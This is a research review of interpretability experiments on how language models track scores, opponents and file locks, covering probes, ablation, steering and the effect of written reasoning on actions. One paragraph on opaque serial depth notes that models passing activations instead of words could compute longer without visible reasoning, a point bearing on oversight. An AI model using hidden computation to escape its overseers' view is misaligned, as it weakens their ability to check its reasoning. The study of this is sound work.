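A probe's weight vector may also be poor for changing a belief, even if it is excellent for reading it. Suppose that activations are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ under both of the opponent's strategies, and that switching strategies shifts their mean by **d**. The best linear probe then has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹**d**, not **d**. It gives less weight to directions with a lot of unrelated variation, even if the model uses those directions.

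### Better play from the decoded beliefs

Sobotka and colleagues also measured how many points the models lost by not making better use of the available information. For each of 1,000 games, they decoded a belief *b* about the opponent's next move and calculated the best response to it,

argmax_a Σ_a′ b(a′) u(a, a′),

where u(a, a′) is the payoff for playing *a* when the opponent plays *a*′. This action had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

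That percentage makes the gap look larger than it is, because Sobotka and colleagues compared one action with the model's full set of action probabilities. If action A is better, a model that plays A 99% of the time still earns less on average than one that always plays it. But they reached the same conclusion using only the model's most likely action, so this comparison doesn't fully explain the gap. The size of the loss is also more informative than how often it occurred. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play, and acting on the decoded belief would have gained it 96.2% of the rest.

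Some of the loss has little to do with beliefs. When A was the best response, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but it gave B a much lower probability when B was best. After the researchers switched the labels, the bias stayed with the letter A. A model with this bias will lose points even in games where the best response doesn't depend on information about the opponent. The probe itself may also have done much of the computation needed to estimate the opponent's strategy, so the result doesn't show that the model had computed the estimate and then failed to use it.

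The gap is smaller in at least one newer model. Sobotka and colleagues had no access to GPT-5.4 mini's activations, so they used the beliefs it stated. Acting on these beliefs would have improved its expected payoff in 8.5% of two-action games and 28.1% of three-action games.

### Is the probe's direction the one the model uses?

A weak steering effect may mean that the model makes little use of its belief about the opponent. It may also mean that the model uses a different representation of that belief, which the probe's direction only partly captures. Sobotka and colleagues reply that the second possibility makes little difference to their conclusion. An accurate estimate is available where the model chooses its action, in a linear form that later parts of the network can easily read. If the representation that governs the action doesn't make full use of this estimate, the model is failing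 to turn available information into good actions. They add that the payoff comparison doesn't depend on steering.

The reply works for their claim about payoffs, but it doesn't settle whether the action depends on the model's estimate of the opponent's strategy. A model could rely heavily on another representation of that estimate and still lose points because it is biased toward A. Also, a component can easily read information in a linear form only if its weights point in the right direction, and training may not have produced such a component.

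In the same paper, writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' action probabilities a great deal but didn't consistently improve their payoffs. So at least part of the problem lies in turning a belief into an action, even when the model can read the belief as text.

In the games with two possible opponent types, Sobotka and colleagues also measured how often the models chose the best response to the true type. When the types differed only in their payoffs, Llama did so 94% of the time and Qwen3 32B 86%, more often than when the prompt stated the types' strategies directly. Yet probes were worst at identifying the type in this condition. The researchers suggest that the models may have chosen their actions directly from the history and the payoffs, without working out the type. If so, a researcher who looked only for a decodable opponent type would have missed the information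 the models used.

### Removing what a probe can read

If a model uses a quantity, removing that quantity from its activations should change its choices. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed a way to do this. They train a linear probe to predict the property and then remove the direction it uses. For a probe with a single weight vector **w**, the new activations are

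**h**′ = **h** − ((**w** · **h**)/(**w** · **w**)) **w**.

The probe now gives the same output for every input. But another probe may still find the property in a different direction, so they train a new one on **h**′ and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Finally, they pass the altered activations to the rest of the model and compare its output with the original.

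They applied this to BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the surrounding text. Before they removed anything, BERT correctly identified about 94% of words when those words were included in its input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
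| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe predicted quite accurately whether a word began a phrase, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties tested, the probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing the property hurt performance. This is some of the clearest evidence that being able to decode information from a model doesn't show that the model uses it.

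BERT may still use phrase boundaries, because Elazar and colleagues removed information about them just before the model's output, after earlier layers could have used it. When they hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%.

The random directions are an essential control because the procedure removed 585 directions to eliminate the detailed part of speech, and removing that many would damage the model whatever they represented. The procedure can also remove information that correlates with the target. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct property back to the model explicitly and retrained the last step. If performance recovered, the loss of that property was enough to explain the damage.

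In a repeated game, the score is correlated with the players' defection counts, so removing the score would also remove most of the information about the counts. If the model then stopped switching between the certain points and the coin flip, researchers would still need the histories with equal counts to tell whether it had been using the score or the counts.

This test can also give the wrong result when the prompt lists all the rounds. If researchers remove the opponent's last move from the activations at layer 20, attention heads in layer 21 can copy it from the list again. The model's choice may then stay the same even though it depends on that move. Removing the information at every later layer would prevent this, but would also do more unrelated damage.

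### Disabling attention heads and setting an action direction

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos identified the five attention heads in Llama-3-8B that attended most to the opponent's past moves and set their output to zero. This changed the probability of cooperating by 0.041. As a positive control, to confirm that the method could affect the choice at all, they disabled all 32 heads in layer 10, which changed the probability by 0.220.

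The experiment can't show that the model hardly uses the opponent's moves. The positive control disabled more than six times as many heads, and the change per head was about the same in both cases (0.008 and 0.007). The effects of individual heads also don't add up, since disabling a single head among the five changed the probability by up to 0.072, more than disabling all five together. The remaining heads could still supply the same information, especially because both players had defected in every round of these histories, so a head that attended only to the model's own moves would pick up the same word.

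The measurement would also need to be different. If a head carries information about the opponent, disabling it should reduce the *difference* between the model's choices after a cooperative history and after a hostile one, but it might not change the average probability of cooperating. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos wanted to know whether particular heads were responsible for the model's tendency to cooperate, and their result is good evidence that these five are not.

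They had much more success with a direction they had extracted for cooperation. They set the activations' component along this direction to a fixed value *c*, a method called *clamping*:

**h**′ = **h** + (c − **v** · **h**)**v**,

where **v** has length 1. They did this only at layer 22 and the last token. As *c* rose from −30 to 30, the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0.000 to 0.925, and the model continued to write fluent text.

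This is strong evidence that the direction can control the action. It doesn't show that the model's action depends on the opponent's moves, because the researchers set the value themselves, regardless of the history. To show that the opponent's moves affect the action through this direction, they would also need evidence that the moves change the value along it, and that holding the value constant stops the moves from affecting the action.

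Such a direction can also be hard to find again. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts and got nearly the same vector each time, with cosines of at least 0.978 between them. But these vectors were almost perpendicular to the original one. When they clamped the new direction at 30, the probability of cooperating rose to 0.51 at most, compared with 0.925 for the original. Consistent results across samples therefore did not guarantee that they had found the direction with the strongest effect on the model's choice.

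## How written reasoning changes what the model computes and uses

In most of the experiments on activations, the model had to choose its move immediately, but many current models write out their reasoning first. This text can contain results that the model couldn't have reached in a single pass. The text can also change what the choice depends on, because the model reads it before choosing.

### Writing out a running total

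Before round 11 of the ten-round game, a model could work out its score by writing these lines.

| Round | Player, opponent | Points | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | C, D | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | D, D | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | C, C | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | D, C | 5 | 12 |
| 6 | D, D | 1 | 13 |
| 7 | C, C | 3 | 16 |
| 8 | D, D | 1 | 17 |
| 9 | C, D | 0 | 17 |
| 10 | C, C | 3 | 20 |

To write the line for round 7, the model only has to find the previous total, look up two moves and add 3 to 13. Without a written line for each round, it has to combine all ten rounds in one pass.

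Writing out reasoning helps because the model runs through all its layers again for every token. Earlier layers can't use a result that first appears in the last layer of the same pass. Once the model writes the result down, the next pass receives it at the first layer. A 48-layer model that writes 500 tokens can therefore run up to 48 × 500 = 24,000 layers in sequence.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps such as written reasoning. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that a version of this measure closely follows the number of layers in open-weight models and has grown slowly in recent years. Some newer designs pass activations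 instead of words from one step to the next, which could let models do much longer calculations without writing them down.

Writing a total also turns computed state into tracked state, because the model can look the number up from then on.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of words with values from −99 to 99 and asked for the sum of the values of several words. When the models had to answer immediately, even DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) could not reliably add more than six values, although in principle a fixed number of layers is enough to add up a score without written reasoning. With written reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432 values and GPT-5 could add 2,176, both with at least 80% accuracy.

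In another of their experiments, the model received one word per turn and replied with the new total, like a player who announces the score after every round. Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning, was almost always right on the first turn, but by turn 15 fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes.

Small error rates compound quickly when a model keeps a running total. If the model updates the total correctly with probability *p* each round, its chance of making *t* correct updates in a row is *p*^*t*. For *p* = 0.99, this is 90% after ten rounds and 74% after thirty, and for *p* = 0.95 it is 60% and 21%.

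In practice *p* also fell as the task went on, partly because mistakes led to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues showed this by inserting wrong totals into the models' earlier replies. They counted an update as correct if the model correctly added the new value to its previous total, even a wrong one, so the decline isn't just old errors carried forward. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after 100 correct totals, but they too got worse when some of the earlier totals were wrong. Wrong earlier totals did not have this effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer.

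### Files that lock and unlock

The most detailed evidence on how reasoning affects actions that depend on a changing state comes from a task that isn't a game. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B manage a simulated file system with three log files and a report. The model must move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and finish with the report locked. It gives one command per turn, for up to eight turns.

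The first message lists which files are locked. After the model's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file. The prompt shows which file was flipped, but not whether it is now locked. The model can work this out from whether the number of flips since the file's lock state was last given is odd or even, as with the player's defections in the ten-round game, or it can use a turn to check the file. The full history of commands and results stays in the prompt.

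The experiment varied whether the model reasoned before each command and how much of its earlier replies stayed in the prompt. The table shows how many of the model's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked file.

| Reasoning before each command | Kept from earlier replies | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| Yes | Commands | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Yes | Commands and short notes | 2.3% | 3.7% |
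| Yes | Commands, notes and reasoning | 1.4% | 3.4% |

Nearly all the benefit came from reasoning at the current step. For Qwen3-8B, this cut violations by 20.9 percentage points, even when the prompt kept none of the earlier reasoning. Keeping the earlier reasoning cut them by only another 0.5 points, which could be chance. The model completed the task without breaking the rule in 74% to 76% of episodes with reasoning and 44% without, so it wasn't reducing violations by avoiding the task. It also checked files about half as often when it reasoned.

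Keeping old reasoning in the prompt mattered more in longer episodes. With sixteen turns and seven flips, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 28.5% of attempts without reasoning. With reasoning, the rate was 4.6% when the prompt kept only commands and 1.7% when it kept everything.

Without reasoning, most of Qwen3-8B's violations involving log files were failures to use information that the model could look up, rather than failures to keep track of flips. Reasoning nearly eliminated these failures. In 106 of the 112 violations without reasoning, the file's last stated value was "locked" and the job hadn't flipped its lock since, so the model had nothing to compute. When asked about such files in similar situations, it almost always answered correctly.

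### Outdated answers and outdated notes

The flips did reveal a failure to compute when Mouseli and Moayedi asked the model directly whether a file was locked. They compared the model's probabilities for "locked" and "unlocked" and summarized the results with the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen locked file gets a higher "locked" score than a randomly chosen unlocked one. Perfect answers give 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the model tends to get the answer backwards.

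| Model | No flip since the last stated value | Odd number of flips | Odd number of flips, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

After an odd number of flips, the last stated value is wrong. A model that always repeated it would score 0, so Qwen3-8B's score of 0.28 means it leaned towards the outdated value. Linear probes on its activations were also much less reliable for outdated values (AUROC 0.47 to 0.69) than for current ones (0.83 to 0.97).

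Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B could report a value from the text but often didn't combine it with a later event, as one would expect from a model that tracks state without computing it. For Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning made actions safer without improving answers about state, so one can't use those answers to judge how well a model will act.

The model's own notes can go out of date in the same way. For each model, Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 histories in which the latest note correctly described a log file as unlocked. They then compared what the model did next with and without an announcement that the job had just flipped that file's lock. This table shows how often the model moved the file when its notes were in the prompt.

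| Model | No flip, so moving is safe | Flip, so moving breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 36 | 31 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 52 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no reasoning | 33 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning | 40 | 1 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B hardly reacted to the flip. The outdated note made this worse. The model moved the newly locked file 31 times with the notes present and 10 times with them removed.

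Reasoning helped, but Qwen3-8B still made 21 errors. In all of them, the job had already flipped the same file, and the model's reasoning often failed to separate the two events. In a new run, numbering the announcements, as in "Event after command 4", cut such errors from 26 to 13. Numbered rounds may help a model follow a game for the same reason.

### What the action depends on

A model that writes before acting also processes more tokens, so any text might help. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts and inserted different texts before the command. These are the results for Qwen3-8B.

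| Text before the command | Attempts to move or delete a file | Attempts on a locked file |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43 | 21 (49%) |
| A row of dots as long as the model's reasoning | 58 | 27 (47%) |
| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 52 | 3 (6%) |

The dots gave the model extra positions to compute at, but unlike a written total, they couldn't feed the result of one step into the first layer at the next step.

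The model could read the correct table, since its answers about the locks became perfect (an AUROC of 1.000), but it often moved files that the table listed as locked. The table also made the model act more and check less (checks fell from 155 to 18), so the number of violations rose even though the violation rate per attempt fell.

Swapping the reasoning between histories gave a much stronger result. In each of 114 pairs of histories, a log file was locked in one version and unlocked in the other. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when using the reasoning it had written for that version, but it did in 43 pairs when given its reasoning from the unlocked version, even though the prompt still said the file was locked. When the reasoning stayed the same, changing the history changed whether the model moved the file in at most two pairs.

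Changing only the statements about the lock from "locked" to "unlocked", or the reverse, had almost no effect, and the model's choice to move the file or leave it changed in only one pair. One edited text from Qwen3.5-9B listed a file as unlocked but still concluded that the model shouldn't touch it, and the model left it alone. The model's action seems to depend more on the conclusion of the reasoning than on the facts given for it.

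Editing a score after the model has finished its written reasoning can understate how much the score affected the model's choice. Suppose a model writes "I have 20 points, so I need the certain 2 points" and then takes them. Changing 20 to 19 may have no effect because the text still contains the conclusion, which the original score may have determined. A better test is to cut the text off right after the number, change the number, and let the model continue.

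Mouseli and Moayedi also used activation patching to compare the model's answer about a lock with its action when it didn't reason. They ended the same history with either a question about the file or a prompt for a command. For the action, patching the history after the word that stated the lock's value, along with the rest of the text around it, recovered up to 57% of the effect in Qwen3-8B. For the answer, the same patch recovered at most 19%, while patching the question recovered up to 72%.

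Part of this difference comes from the comparison itself, because the question names the file and the prompt for a command doesn't. The model can therefore gather facts about the file at the question's tokens, as Tang and colleagues found with boxes.

Even for the answer itself, a direction that works well for reading the lock can work poorly for changing it. In Qwen3-8B's later layers, one probe read the lock with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, but patching along its direction recovered at most 2% of the effect. Patching along the average difference between the two versions recovered about as much as replacing the whole vector.

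### Changing beliefs about an opponent

Each flip of a lock has one definite effect, but an opponent's behavior often fits several strategies, so a model can reason about it for much longer without working out which one the opponent is using.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues tracked this process in 250 games, 50 against each of their five opponents. They cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence, and each time asked their multiple-choice question about the opponent and a similar one about the model's own move.

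In round 10 of one game against tit-for-tat, the probability of tit-for-tat fluctuated before settling near 1 around sentence 50 of the model's reasoning. At sentence 67, the model returned to one of its earlier defections. By sentence 75, the probability of tit-for-tat had fallen to nearly 0, and the probability of defecting was rising.

In 94.6% of the rounds against tit-for-tat that ended with the wrong answer, the model had given the right one at some earlier point. This may overstate how often the model had worked out the answer. The model already favored tit-for-tat in 49% of rounds before it began to reason, and with so many readings in each round, the right answer could sometimes rank first by chance. It would be useful to compare this figure with how often rounds that ended with the right answer had a wrong one earlier.

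The model's belief about its opponent's strategy usually settled before its choice of move. The belief stopped changing after a median of 29% of the reasoning against always defect, 40% against always cooperate, and 88% against tit-for-tat, while the choice of move settled at 98%. Changes in belief also predicted later changes in the choice of move better than the reverse. This is consistent with beliefs guiding the move, but swapping the reasoning is a more direct test.

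The effect of reasoning on the quality of play varied with the opponent.

| Opponent | Probability of the best move before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Always defect | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Random | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Grim trigger | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.71 | 0.35 |

Reasoning seems to have helped against four opponents and hurt against one, tit-for-tat. Defecting is best against three of the four, and against the fourth, grim trigger, once it has started to retaliate. Cooperating is best against tit-for-tat. But after reasoning, the model was more likely to defect against tit-for-tat as well. Its probability of defecting rose from 0.29 to 0.65 against tit-for-tat, and from 0.27–0.34 to 0.83–0.94 against the three opponents where defecting is always best.

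Much of the improvement could therefore come from a general shift towards defection. This would also explain the model's nearly optimal play against the random opponent, which it rarely recognized. The shift was smaller against tit-for-tat, so the model didn't ignore the opponent altogether.

Against opponents that were hard to identify, the model spent about half of its late-game reasoning repeating the history and going back over earlier steps, and it left other calculations until near the end. This may be one reason for the difficulty. A short tally of how the opponent had responded to each of the model's moves might save much of this work, although nobody has tested this in these games.

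### Correct calculations and wrong choices

Models can also do a calculation correctly and then not act on it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using a bandit problem in which Gemma 2 27B pressed buttons with unknown average rewards. They told it to follow the upper confidence bound rule, which assigns each button a value and selects the highest. In one example, the model wrote the value as

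average reward + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* counts the steps and *n* is the number of times it has pressed that button. The second term favors buttons that the model has rarely pressed, and it is infinite for a button it has never pressed.

The model calculated the right button 87% of the time, but chose it in only 21% of those cases. In 58% of them, it made the *greedy* choice, the button with the highest value among those it had already tried. The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%.

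Schmied and colleagues counted a choice as greedy only if it differed from the best one, which can happen only while some buttons are untried. The gap is therefore mostly a failure to try new buttons rather than a general inability to act on calculations. In a separate test, the model performed nearly as well as the rule itself when it had to try every button first.

The example also shows that the mistake can happen within the reasoning. The model gave the untried buttons infinite values and wrote that it would explore them later. It then wrote that the green button, which it had already pressed several times, had the highest value, and chose green. The action followed the written conclusion, as it did with the edited reasoning about locked files, but the conclusion contradicted the model's own calculation.

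Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 on their own reasoning, rewarding choices that earned more. Both models lost fewer points after training. With ten buttons, the share that the smaller model tried rose by 12 percentage points. Adding a training bonus for trying new buttons raised the share tried from 50% to 70%. When the smaller model was trained without written reasoning, it barely matched the untrained model that used written reasoning.

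Before training, the smaller model often chose the button that appeared most frequently in the history, even if another had given higher rewards. Training also cut the share of such choices from 70% to 35% when the history contained up to ten repetitions of a button. The researchers conclude that training also narrows the gap between what the model calculates and what it chooses, but they measured that gap only in the untrained 27-billion-parameter model.

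### Reasoning afresh, keeping notes or using a program

Someone who wants a model to take the score into account has three main options. The model can recalculate the score before every move, the model can keep notes from round to round, or a program can keep score and add the total to the prompt.

The file system task gives the most support to working out the score again each round, because the model can then take every new event into account. This takes more text, and the model can still miscount or abandon a correct conclusion. It may also stop reasoning unnoticed. When Mouseli and Moayedi used a plain-text format and kept only commands from earlier turns, Qwen3-8B wrote fewer than 20 characters of reasoning in 87% of turns, compared with 13% when the prompt included its earlier reasoning. Sinha and colleagues saw a similar effect when they removed earlier reasoning from models that had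 only a prompt telling them to reason step by step. Researchers should therefore check that the model is still reasoning late in the game.

Notes save work, but they can go out of date, and one wrong total can lead to others. Asking the model to check its previous total does not reliably fix this. When Sinha and colleagues tried it, Gemma 3 models did better at first but ran out of context sooner, while Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new mistakes during the check. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better. This can work for a score because the latest total includes all earlier payoffs, but a player who forgets the earlier rounds may no longer be able to identify the opponent's strategy.

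Models also differ widely in how much they rely on old reasoning. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, removed all reasoning from earlier turns of tool-calling tasks but kept the actions and their results. Across eight open-weight models, the change in success rate ranged from a gain of 3.9 percentage points to a loss of 51.3. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports a gain of about 2% to 5% from keeping old reasoning in Qwen3 models. The tiny effect in the short file system task may not hold elsewhere.

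Researchers may not know whether the model sees its reasoning from earlier turns. According to Li, Jia and colleagues, Anthropic's servers remove this reasoning by default, and DeepSeek's interface ignores it if a user sends it back.

A program can keep score without errors, but somebody has to decide in advance which quantities it should track. The model may also fail to use them, as with the correct table of locks. The model did no reasoning after that table, so a supplied total might still work well for a model that reasons before choosing. In the bandit experiments by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, GPT-4 succeeded only when it had both the averages and an instruction to reason step by step.

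To test this combination, researchers could let the model reason before it chooses in the control described earlier, where the prompt lists every round but sometimes gives a wrong total. They could also check whether the model's reasoning copies the printed total or adds up the rounds again.
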